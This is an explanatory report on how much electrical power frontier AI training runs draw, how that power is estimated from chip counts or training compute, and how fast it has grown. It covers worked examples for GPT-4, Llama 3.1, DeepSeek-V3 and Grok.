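# The power draw of frontier AI training runs and how fast it grows

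## Power, energy and training runs: the basic terms

A training run is the computation that produces one artificial intelligence (AI) model. The model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. Software feeds it data, mostly text, compares its predictions with the actual data, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats the cycle a great many times. No single machine could do this for a leading model in a reasonable time, so developers spread the work over thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and run them together for weeks or months. The largest runs use hundreds of thousands of chips. One such run now needs enough electricity to concern utilities and grid operators.

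The chips in a training run work in step. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026), an engineering paper on power supplies, describes thousands of processors that compute at high power and pause at intervals to exchange results. The run therefore behaves as one large electrical load, so it makes sense to speak of a run's power.

Where a run begins and ends is partly a matter of convention. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes three stages. The company pretrained its model on 23.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words), then trained it more briefly on selected data. It then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, using about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. A figure for "the run" may or may not include that last stage. The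 disclosure guidance reproduced in *What Carries Forward?* (2026) calls for counting the computation of all stages of the final model, but not experiments or abandoned models, which use a substantial amount. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) shows that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development computing at each of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

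### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. Power is measured in watts (W); a megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is average power multiplied by time, so it is measured in watt-hours. A training run that draws a steady 100 MW for 100 days, or 2,400 hours, uses 240,000 megawatt-hours, which is 240 gigawatt-hours (GWh). A run at 200 MW for 50 days and a run at 50 MW for 200 days each use the same 240 GWh, but the first needs an electrical supply four times as large as the second.

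*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), which estimates what it would take to train models in Brazil and Mexico, keeps the two calculations apart. In slightly simplified form they are:

- Peak load (MW) = number of GPUs × rated power per GPU (W) × building overhead ÷ 1,000,000
- Energy (MWh) = peak load (MW) × days × 24

Energy, unlike power, depends on how long a run lasts. Few developers publish enough to check this arithmetic on a real run, but *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open model from a Swiss public project, provides the necessary figures. It gives a realistic schedule of about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs and assumes 560 W for each module (a GPU and its companion processor). That makes 2.3 MW, or about 5 GWh over 90 days. The report on the next version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), shows how much an energy figure depends on what it includes. The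 training segments in its logs used about 1.1 GWh, while the whole project's allocation of computing time corresponds to about 5 GWh. The smaller figure leaves out later training stages, evaluation and trial runs.

Grid planners care mainly about power, because supply and demand on a grid have to balance at every moment, and lines and transformers must carry the highest load that occurs, however briefly. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) lists four difficulties with AI training, none of which an annual energy total shows: the size of the load, its swings from second to second, faster oscillations, and the concentration of many such loads in a few places.

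A training run's carbon emissions are calculated from the energy it uses. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025), for example, multiplies each run's kilowatt-hours by the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour, which it puts at 0.004 kg for a supercomputer running on river hydropower. At that rate, the 240 GWh run in the earlier example would emit 960 tonnes of carbon dioxide. On a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, it would emit 96,000 tonnes. Both totals would be the same whether the run drew 50 MW or 200 MW.

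### Measuring the computation

The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run, around 10²⁶ for a recent leading model. Ostrovsky notes that if everyone on Earth did one operation every second, that many would take about 400 million years.

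FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, is a speed. The older abbreviation FLOPS can mean either the number of operations or the speed, and *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the research institute Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), avoids it for that reason. The same paper describes frontier models as those trained with the most compute, but its cutoff varies. One trend line uses the top ten models at the time of release, and another uses the top five. The largest run is the single run with the highest power draw up to a given date.

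Chips never reach their rated speed over a whole run, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilization is the share of the rated FLOP/s that a run achieves, and EPRI puts it at 30–40% for most large runs. The terms fit together as follows:

Training compute = number of chips × rated FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centers, an Nvidia H100 GPU has a rated speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. At 35% utilization, 100,000 of them would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 days. The chip is half as fast with the more precise 16-bit numbers, so the same computation would take about 33 days.

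Utilization also has a second meaning. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume 80% utilization for AI training servers. They mean the average intensity of work over a year, with active training counted as roughly 100%, so their figure does not contradict the 30–40%. A run at 35% utilization in the first sense draws more than 35% of its rated power, because chips still use electricity while they wait. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers already average around 70% of their rated power.

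Energy efficiency is computing speed per unit of power, measured in FLOP/s per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so this is the same as FLOP per joule. A 700 W H100 has a rated efficiency of about 2.8 trillion FLOP per joule in 8-bit format.

### From the chip to the building

That 700 W is the chip's thermal design power (TDP), the amount of heat its cooling system must be able to remove. Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves as heat, so TDP approximates the most power the chip can draw in sustained heavy use, though short peaks can exceed it.

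AI chips account for only part of the power a training run draws. Servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and fans, and network switches connect them. IT power is the sum of all this equipment. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and the losses in converting and distributing electricity. Using Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that server power is 1.53 times GPU power, IT power is 1.14 times server power, and facility power is typically 1.4 times IT power. A chip with a TDP of 1,000 W thus accounts for about 1,530 W of server power, 1,740 W of IT power and 2,440 W of facility power. Two correct figures for the same run can therefore differ by a factor of more than two if one counts only the chips and the other counts the whole facility.

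Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. A PUE of 1, the minimum, would mean that all the power went to the computing equipment. Operators usually report PUE as an annual average based on energy use. Epoch AI instead uses peak PUE, the ratio of facility power capacity to IT power capacity, which tends to be slightly higher because cooling systems work hardest on hot days. It assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence for a site.

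### Peak capacity and average draw

Power figures for training runs are usually peak figures. EPRI warns that a data center with a peak capacity of 100 MW will probably not consume that much around the clock. In this report, "power draw" means peak power unless otherwise specified.

Measurements support the warning. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) studied servers with eight H100 chips and a manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kilowatts (kW). Even heavy training workloads averaged no more than 76% of that rating. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which power peaked at 8.4 kW, 18% below the rating. Epoch AI estimates that whole AI data centers use 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. If the 100 MW in the earlier example were a peak and the average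 were 70 MW, the run would use 168 GWh instead of 240.

Planners have to allow for peak power draw as well as the average, because the machines in a training run peak at the same time. In most large collections of machines, the peaks fall at different times and partly cancel out. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to smooth swings in power draw, gives the example of a load that draws 35 MW while its chips compute and 7 MW while they communicate, switching between the two in milliseconds.

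Power plants show the same gap. Grand Coulee, a hydroelectric plant in Washington State, has the largest capacity of any US plant, at 7,079 MW in 2022 according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. It generated about 21.2 million MWh that year, an average of only 2,400 MW. The EIA notes that several nuclear plants with much less capacity generate more electricity in a year, because they run closer to full power.

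### A sense of scale

The average US household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, according to the EIA's *Energy use in homes*. That equals a constant draw of 1.2 kW. At full draw, a 20 MW training run uses as much power as about 17,000 such households, a 150 MW run as much as 125,000, and a 1 GW run as much as more than 800,000. EPRI's estimates are close to 20 MW for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 150 MW for xAI's Grok 3 (2025). One gigawatt is about the IT power of the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), although operators can divide a site among many workloads.

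| Load or plant | Power | Type of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US household | 1.2 kW | average | EIA |
| **Training run of 20 MW** | 20 MW | peak | example |
| Albany, New York | roughly 50 MW | approximate demand | Epoch AI |
| **Training run of 150 MW** | 150 MW | peak | example |
| San Diego | about 800 MW | average | Epoch AI |
| **Training run of 1 GW** | 1,000 MW | peak | example |
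| Seattle | about 1,700 MW | peak | Ostrovsky |
| Palo Verde nuclear plant, Arizona | 3,937 MW | capacity | EIA |
| Grand Coulee hydroelectric plant | 7,079 MW | capacity | EIA |
| New York City | 11,000 MW | peak | Epoch AI |

### Growth factors and doubling times

Researchers express growth in two ways. A growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies each year, so 2x a year means that it doubles annually and growth of 40% a year is a factor of 1.4. A doubling time is the period the quantity takes to double. The conversion uses logarithms:

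Doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log (growth factor)

EPRI puts the growth in power of the largest runs at 2.2x a year, which means it doubles about every 10.5 months. At 4x a year, the doubling time is six months, and at 1.4x it is a little over two years. Some publications give both the annual factor and the doubling time for the same finding. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5x a year, doubling every nine months.

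Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that, as of 2025, the power used to train frontier models doubles every year. It also reports that the record capacity of a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is a factor of about 2.3 a year. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every twelve months grows 32-fold, while one that doubles every ten months grows 64-fold. A forecast for 2030 therefore depends heavily on small differences in the measured rate.

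This report covers how much power the largest training run draws, how fast that figure has grown, what accounts for the growth, and whether it is realistic to expect a single run to draw several gigawatts by 2030.

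## How the power of a single run is estimated

Developers rarely publish the power draw of a training run, so outside researchers estimate it from other facts. If they know which chips the developer used and how many, they use the chip method, starting from the manufacturer's power rating and allowing for the rest of the equipment in the building. If the chip count is secret, they use the compute method, calculating from the training compute how much hardware would have finished the job in the time available.

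### The chip method

The calculation multiplies four numbers:

Power draw = number of chips × TDP × server overhead × PUE

According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, the type and number of chips come from developers' papers and statements, and the TDP comes from hardware specifications. Epoch AI sets the server overhead at 1.82, based on the specifications of an Nvidia server rated at 10.2 kW, of which its eight H100 chips account for 5.6 kW. The average for the hardware used to train other models in the database is 1.79. Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.08 for models published in 2025 and a slightly higher one for older models, based on Google's disclosures.

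The multipliers more than double the power attributed to a single H100. The chip has a TDP of 700 W, but its one-eighth share of the server's rating is 1,275 W. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, processors, network cards and power supplies inside the server account for the extra 575 W. A large cluster also needs storage servers, switches and optical links, which bring the total to about 1,500 W per chip, as EPRI notes. SemiAnalysis therefore puts the IT power of a cluster of 100,000 H100s at about 150 MW. Cooling adds to this, so each chip accounts for 1,800 W at a PUE of 1.2 and 2,100 W at a PUE of 1.4.

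Epoch AI's formula gives only about 1,380 W per H100, even with cooling included. Its overhead factor of 1.82 covers a single server, so it leaves out most of the equipment that connects servers. Its PUE of 1.08 is also realistic only for the most efficient operators.

Later work at the same institute uses larger allowances for power used outside the GPUs. In December 2025 Luke Emberson and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI published *GPUs account for about 40% of power usage in AI data centers*. They derived the 40% figure from the multipliers given earlier for GB200 systems, the generation after the H100. By Epoch AI's breakdown, the rest of the server takes about 22% of the power, other IT equipment 9%, and cooling, conversion losses and lighting about 29%. That last share assumes a PUE of 1.4, the average of two industry estimates, 1.44 and 1.35. Real sites will vary, partly because some types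 of chiller are up to twice as efficient as others.

Epoch AI has used other combinations. Its guide to a separate database of GPU clusters, also called *Estimation*, pairs the 1.82 overhead with a PUE for specialized AI facilities, which averaged 1.14 in 2023. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4 uses an overhead of 2.03 and a PUE of 1.2. Its estimate of the power needed by all AI chips sold uses a single multiplier of 2.5.

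| Epoch AI calculation | Multipliers | Total | Power for a 700 W chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of AI models | 1.82 × 1.08 | 1.97 | 1,380 W |
| Database of GPU clusters | 1.82 × 1.14 | 2.07 | 1,450 W |
| Grok 4 estimate | 2.03 × 1.2 | 2.44 | 1,710 W |
| GB200 data centers | 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 | 2.44 | 1,710 W |
| All AI chips sold | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1,750 W |

The highest total is 27% above the lowest, so two estimates for the same number and type of chips can differ by that much without either containing a mistake.

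The chip method also needs a TDP, and manufacturers do not always publish one. Epoch AI could not find it for some Chinese chips or for the TPU v5p, one of Google's in-house AI chips.

### The compute method

If the number of chips is unknown, the calculation runs backwards from the amount of work:

Power draw = training compute ÷ (duration × utilization × energy efficiency)

Dividing a run's training compute by its duration gives its average speed. Dividing that speed by utilization gives the rated speed of the hardware, and dividing the rated speed by energy efficiency, in FLOP/s per watt, gives the power in watts. This estimate covers only the equipment included in the efficiency figure. A chip's own rating covers only the chip, so the overheads described above still have to be added.

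Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 100 days, with 40% utilization, on H100s:

1. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run must average about 1.16 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
2. At 40% utilization, that takes hardware with a rated speed of 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
3. An H100 has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, a figure the technology site Tom's Hardware also uses, so the run needs about 29,000 chips.
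4. At 1,500 W each, 29,000 chips draw 43.5 MW, or roughly 44 MW.

The chips alone would draw only about 20 MW. The 44 MW is IT power, which excludes cooling. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling would raise the total to about 52 MW.

Using a newer chip changes the estimate considerably. Nvidia's B200 has a TDP of 1,000 W and, according to EPRI, is 127% faster than the H100, so the same run would need about 12,700 of them. With the server and network overheads for GB200 systems, each chip accounts for about 1,740 W of IT power, for a total of 22 MW. Cooling capacity at xAI's Colossus 2 site supports the per-chip figure. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers there, with about 200 MW of cooling capacity, and judged this enough for roughly 110,000 GB200 chips, or 1,800 W each.

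The number format matters as much as the choice of chip. Both chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the developer could train entirely in 8-bit format at the same utilization, the B200 run would need only 11 MW. An estimator who does not know the format can therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

### Why training compute alone does not fix the power

In the H100 example, suppose the developer wants the model in 10 days instead of 100. The compute is the same, so the cluster has to be ten times as fast. It would need about 290,000 chips and 435 MW. The energy would stay at about 104 GWh at full draw.

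Real runs show the same trade-off. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 over 90 to 100 days, at an estimated power of around 20 MW. SemiAnalysis calculates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s could repeat the run in about four days with 8-bit numbers. That cluster would draw 150 MW of IT power, roughly seven times as much, for the same training compute.

Epoch AI's table of training runs lists Falcon-180B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an estimated 3.1 MW. ByteDance's MegaScale took a similar 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but drew an estimated 9.4 MW. Falcon's run was unusually slow, lasting about 180 days according to EPRI.

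The compute method therefore needs a duration as well as a compute figure, and developers often disclose neither. Epoch AI has two ways of estimating compute without knowing the hardware. If the size of the model and its training data are public, a common rule for language models is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active ones. If these details are secret too, Epoch AI estimates the compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This estimate is much rougher because scores also depend on the quality of the data and methods.

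### Testing the compute method on two known runs

Two developers have disclosed enough to test the compute method. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule above gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3.4 × 10²⁴ in Epoch AI's table. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 chips.

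Suppose an outsider knew the compute and the duration but not the number of chips. Assuming 40% utilization and using the 16-bit rating, they would estimate about 1,760 chips, which is 14% too low. But DeepSeek did much of the computation in 8-bit format. An outsider who knew this and used the 8-bit rating would get a worse estimate of about 880 chips, less than half the true number, because the run achieved much less than 40% of that higher rating.

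The same test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B underestimates the number of chips by about a quarter. The model's training compute was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and EPRI reports that training took 90 days. At 40% utilization, that implies about 12,200 H100s. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) implies that Meta used about 16,000, since it puts DeepSeek's cluster at about an eighth the size of Meta's. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million GPU-hours for the model, which helps explain the gap. The run achieved about 34% utilization rather than 40%, and 16,000 chips would have needed only about 80 days to accumulate those hours.

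### Estimates for GPT-4, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3

The chip method can be applied directly to Llama and DeepSeek-V3 because their chip counts are public, which makes these the most reliable of the estimates. At Epoch AI's 1,380 W per chip, Llama's 16,000 H100s draw about 22 MW and DeepSeek-V3's 2,048 H800s draw about 2.8 MW. Epoch AI's table lists 22 MW and 2.7 MW, and EPRI rounds DeepSeek-V3's figure to 3 MW.

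Estimates of GPT-4's power draw are less certain because they rest on secondhand reports; OpenAI has not disclosed the hardware it used. Epoch AI's table gives 19 MW, while EPRI gives 22 MW. Both numbers come from Epoch AI's work, so neither independently confirms the other.

| Model | Release | Chips | Approximate duration | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | undisclosed | 90–100 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 19–22 MW |
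| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | about 16,000 H100s | 80–90 days | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 22 MW |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 57 days | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3 MW |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | about 80,000–100,000 H100s | 120 days | 3.5–4 × 10²⁶ | 110–150 MW |

Llama 3.1 used nearly twice as much compute as GPT-4 for about the same power, mostly because its chips were a generation newer.

The power figures commonly used for Grok 3 are 110, 139 and 150 MW. All three refer to xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, but they measure different things.

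- **110 MW** is Epoch AI's estimate from the chip method. At 1,380 W per chip, it corresponds to about 80,000 H100s. For the 100,000 that EPRI reports as a minimum, the same formula would give 138 MW.
- **139 MW** is the IT power capacity of the whole site on September 2, 2024, in Epoch AI's data on data centers. It leaves out cooling, and it does not depend on how many of the chips worked on Grok 3. That it nearly matches the 138 MW above is a coincidence.
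- **150 MW** is EPRI's figure for the peak capacity of the site, equal to 100,000 chips at 1,500 W. EPRI's power figures are supposed to include cooling. SemiAnalysis, however, gets the same 150 MW for a cluster of that size from IT equipment alone.

If SemiAnalysis is right about the IT power, the whole facility would have drawn about 180 MW at a PUE of 1.2. With 80,000 chips, it would have drawn about 144 MW. A reasonable central estimate for the facility is 150 MW, with 110 MW near the bottom of the plausible range and 180 MW near the top. The site's IT capacity had reached 278 MW by February 17, 2025, the day xAI released Grok 3, so using that day's capacity as the power of the run would overstate it by roughly a factor of two.

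The compute method gives a similar answer. A run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization over 120 days would need about 84,000 H100s and 127 MW of IT power. With EPRI's rounder figure of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the run would need 96,000 chips and 145 MW. The agreement is encouraging, but compute estimates for secretive developers often start from an assumed number of chips. If this one did, the calculation partly just returns that assumed number.

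### What counts as one run

These examples assume that a run uses one group of identical chips in one building from start to finish, but many runs do not. A workable definition of a run's power is the highest total draw, at any one time, of all the machines working on the final model. This excludes machines used for experiments or abandoned models, even in the same building.

Under this definition, the power of a run is the sum over all the sites used, wherever they are. Google trained its Gemini models across several data centers, and EPRI cites a statement by Jeff Dean, one of the project's leaders, that the sites for Gemini 1.5 were in more than one metropolitan area. Epoch AI lists 18 MW for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but a single site may not have carried all of that load. A grid operator would need the figure for each site, which Google has not published.

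EPRI points out that developers may do reinforcement learning on different machines from those they use for pretraining. The power of the run then depends on whether the two stages overlap in time. If pretraining draws 100 MW and reinforcement learning draws 30 MW elsewhere, the run's power is 130 MW if they overlap and 100 MW if reinforcement learning comes later. The energy of the two stages adds up in either case.

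Including the stages after pretraining makes almost no difference for DeepSeek-V3, because they took less than 5% of the GPU-hours. It matters more for recent models. Reflection reports that its Beam model had four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300s. At 1,800 W per chip, the figure for the slightly older GB200, that would have needed around 19 MW, about as much as the whole GPT-4 run.

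When one model is built on another, its compute and power figures can cover different stages of training. Google's Minerva, released in June 2022, is its PaLM model trained further on mathematics. In Epoch AI's table, Minerva has slightly more training compute than PaLM (2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 2.5 × 10²⁴) but only a sixth of the power (0.33 MW against 2.0 MW). The compute figure includes PaLM's original training, while the power figure covers only the machines used for the later training. Estimating training time from these figures would make Minerva's run seem more than six times as long as PaLM's. Under the definition above, Minerva's power is PaLM's 2.0 MW, the higher figure of the two stages.

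Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning has the same problem as Minerva. Its listed compute is the same as that of Phi-4, the model it builds on, but its power is about a sixtieth of Phi-4's. Anyone who uses the table to relate compute to power has to exclude such models or correct their entries.

The power used to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, is hard to estimate because nobody outside xAI knows how many chips the run used. EPRI groups it with Grok 3, at 100,000 or more H100s and around 150 MW. But xAI's Colossus cluster had since doubled to 200,000 GPUs, and EPRI says it is unclear how many were running when xAI trained Grok 4. Tom's Hardware later reported that 230,000 GPUs were being used to train Grok, including 30,000 GB200s. If the run used all 200,000 of the older chips at once, it would have drawn about 300 MW. The available evidence supports a range of 150 to 300 MW, but no particular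 number within it.

### Checking an estimate against an energy figure

An energy estimate provides a partial check on a power estimate. Epoch AI calculates that training Grok 4 took 310 GWh of electricity, about as much as 30,000 US households use in a year. The calculation is:

246 million H100-hours × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.2 × ¾ ≈ 310 GWh

The factor of 2.03 accounts for equipment other than the GPUs, and the 1.2 is the power usage effectiveness (PUE). The final factor converts peak power to average power, since training typically draws about three-quarters of its peak.

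If the run used 100,000 chips, the 246 million hours would take about 102 days. At EPRI's 150 MW, with the same three-quarters factor, the run would use 277 GWh, 11% less than Epoch AI's figure. The difference comes entirely from the overheads, because Epoch AI's multipliers imply a peak of 171 MW for 100,000 chips. The two estimates are consistent by this test.

The test cannot show how many chips there were, because 200,000 chips would have finished the run in 51 days at twice the power and used the same energy. It also doesn't verify the 246 million hours, which Epoch AI derived from Grok 3's training resources and an assumption about how much xAI scaled up. Epoch AI acknowledges that xAI's public statements on the subject are often vague.

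These inputs may be unreliable. EPRI's figures suggest that Grok 3 was trained on 100,000 chips for 120 days, which would take 288 million chip-hours. That is more than Epoch AI's total for Grok 4, which was supposed to be the larger effort. Either the Grok 3 run was smaller or shorter than EPRI's figures suggest, or the Grok 4 total is too low.

### How large the errors are

Even when the chip count is known, the chip method relies on rated power, and servers usually draw less than their rating. The 8.4 kW peak mentioned earlier, from a stress test in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), works out to 1,050 W per H100, compared with the rated 1,275 W. In *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?*, Mytton suggests 75% of the rating as a rule of thumb but notes that the share varies widely. A single number also doesn't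 show how power swings within a run, which happens every second or two according to the Uptime Institute, a data center research organization.

Ratings that are too high and overheads that are too low partly cancel out. If the chip type and number are public, as with Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, an error range of about ±30% is reasonable. For an H100 cluster, that means roughly 1,100 to 2,100 W per chip, which covers all the multipliers above and the measured servers. Llama's 22 MW could then be between 15 and 29 MW.

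If only the approximate size of the cluster is known, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. This applies to Grok 4 and probably to GPT-4. The estimate for GPT-4 also has a rough upper limit, because the only site that Epoch AI's data links to OpenAI before the model's release had 48 MW of IT capacity. If the true figure was far higher, either there was a second site or the data is wrong.

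Power estimates based on compute alone are even less certain. Epoch AI rates its figures for training compute, parameters and dataset size as "confident" (within a factor of 3), "likely" (within a factor of 10) or "speculative" (within a factor of 31), each with 90% confidence. The ratings don't cover power, but any error in the compute figure carries over in full to the power estimate, and uncertainty about duration, utilization and number format adds to it. Even with a "confident" compute figure, the power estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three or four.

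A comparison between two runs is more reliable than either run's estimate, as long as the same method produced both estimates. If Epoch AI's server overhead is 15% too low, it is too low for both Llama and DeepSeek-V3, and Llama's run still drew about eight times as much power. Comparisons that mix estimates from different sources lose this advantage. Grok 3 drew 5.8 times as much power as GPT-4 according to Epoch AI's table, and 6.8 times as much according to EPRI's figures.

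## How fast the power of the largest runs has grown

The power draw of the largest training runs has roughly doubled every year since the early 2010s. This growth rate is more certain than the power draw of most individual runs, because errors common to all the estimates cancel out. But the estimated rate depends on which runs researchers compare, and many developers publish nothing about their runs.

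### A line through the frontier models

Epoch AI has enough information to estimate the power used to train 211 of the more than 1,000 notable models in its database. Of those, 45 came out in 2010 or later and ranked among the top ten in training compute when released. The estimates for these 45 range from 0.4 to 2 kW for image-recognition models of 2011 to 110 MW for Grok 3.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of power:

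log₁₀(power) = a + b × time in years

Steady percentage growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the annual growth factor is 10 to the power b. The fit gives a factor of 2.1, so power doubles about every 11 months. EPRI quotes this result with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.3. Epoch AI now publishes an interval of 1.9 to 2.2. Its robustness check, which uses a top-ten sample of the same size, gives a factor of 2.0 with an interval of 1.7 to 2.4. All three intervals include an exact doubling each year. They reflect only the scatter of the models around the line, not the effect of undisclosed runs or of any errors that grew or shrank over time.

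Epoch AI finds that training power draw grew 2.1x a year for the top 20 models and 2.2x for the top five, so the cutoff makes little difference near the frontier. Across all 175 notable models in the same check, it grew 1.8x a year. If the 2.1x and 1.8x rates held for ten years, the ratio of frontier models' power draw to that of notable models overall would grow almost fivefold.

EPRI's August 2025 white paper gives a growth rate of 2.2x a year. It uses the narrower group because its subject is the very largest runs. Its sample is the running top five, meaning models that ranked among the five with the most training compute at release and have enough published data for a power estimate. A model that ranked seventh at release is in Epoch AI's main sample but not in EPRI's, which also starts later, in 2012.

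The growth rates of 2.1x and 2.2x per year differ by well under the uncertainty of either figure. Both come from the same database, so their agreement only weakly confirms them. Over five years, though, the lower rate multiplies power by 41 and the higher one by 52.

EPRI describes its 2.2x a year as growth from 2018 to 2025. Its chart begins in 2018, but its regression also includes older models. Growth in power could have slowed since 2018, as growth in training compute did, from 6.7x a year before 2018 to 4.2x a year since, but a rough check suggests it didn't. In Epoch AI's table, the four 2018 models trained with the most compute drew a geometric mean of 0.13 MW, and the top four from 2024 and 2025 drew 30 MW. That is growth of about 2.4x a year, although four models at each end are too few for a precise rate.

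### From the top five to the largest run

EPRI's regression line runs through the middle of its sample, so it describes a typical top-five model, not the largest run. A line fitted only to the record runs would rest on very few points. EPRI instead raised the top-five line by 0.84 standard deviations of the residuals (the distances between individual models and the line). If the residuals are normally distributed, about one top-five model in five should lie above the raised line.

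Raising the line by 0.84 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale multiplies every value by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. That factor is 2 to the power 0.84, or 1.8, if one standard deviation corresponds to a doubling of power, and 2.5 if it corresponds to a tripling.

The raised line reaches about 80 MW at the start of 2025, though EPRI's main text gives the starting point as around 100 MW. Grok 3 came out seven weeks later, and its training run drew 150 MW by EPRI's estimate. At 2.2x a year, the line would not reach 150 MW until about October 2025.

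Extended backward, the line fits the records only loosely. In May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, the line is at 2.1 MW, while Epoch AI's estimate for that model is 4.8 MW. In March 2023 the line is at 19 MW, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. In July 2024 it is at 56 MW, but the highest documented draw was Llama 3.1's 22 MW. The 80 MW baseline is therefore a reasonable smoothed value, but since May 2020 the highest documented draw has ranged from about a quarter of the line's value, just before GPT-4 and again just before Grok 3, to 2.3 times its value at GPT-3's release.

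### Growth between record runs

It takes only two runs to calculate a growth rate by hand:

Growth factor = (later power ÷ earlier power)^(1 ÷ years between them)

Training power rose from 4.8 MW for GPT-3 to 110 MW for Grok 3, a factor of 23 in 4.7 years, or about 1.9x a year. Starting from GPT-4 instead gives 2.5x a year.

| First run | Last run | Years | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
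| GPT-3, 4.8 MW | GPT-4, 19 MW | 2.8 | 4.0-fold | 1.6x |
| GPT-3, 4.8 MW | Llama 3.1, 22 MW | 4.2 | 4.6-fold | 1.4x |
| GPT-3, 4.8 MW | Grok 3, 110 MW | 4.7 | 23-fold | 1.9x |
| GPT-4, 19 MW | Grok 3, 110 MW | 1.9 | 5.8-fold | 2.5x |
| GPT-4, 22 MW (EPRI) | Grok 3, 150 MW (EPRI) | 1.9 | 6.8-fold | 2.7x |

The results vary so much because the record rises in jumps. No frontier model in Epoch AI's table exceeded GPT-3's power until GPT-4, almost three years later. The record then barely moved until Grok 3 raised it fivefold. Average growth since GPT-3 was therefore 1.4x a year if measured in the summer of 2024, and 1.9x a year if measured seven months later.

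Release dates distort the shorter intervals further. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. According to EPRI, xAI finished pretraining Grok 3 in early January 2025, about six weeks before its release. Measured between the dates training finished, the interval is 2.4 years instead of 1.9, and the growth from 19 to 110 MW is 2.1x a year instead of 2.5x. Most of the apparent acceleration after GPT-4 thus comes from OpenAI's long wait before releasing the model.

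### The power of AI supercomputers

Another approach is to measure the machines instead of the models. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 large clusters of AI chips that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Their regressions used 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest, by 16-bit speed, when they started up. The power requirement of these systems grew 2.0x a year. In January 2019 the highest requirement was 13 MW, at Summit, a scientific supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was about 300 MW, at xAI's Colossus.

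Comparing those two machines alone gives growth of 1.7x a year. This understates the growth of the group because Summit was one of several early systems far larger than the typical leading machine of their time.

Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, estimates from a fit to 60 systems that power grew 1.9x a year. EPRI gets 1.95x from the same data. EPRI also estimates 1.88x indirectly, by dividing the 2.5x annual growth in the systems' computing speed by the 1.33x annual gain in energy efficiency.

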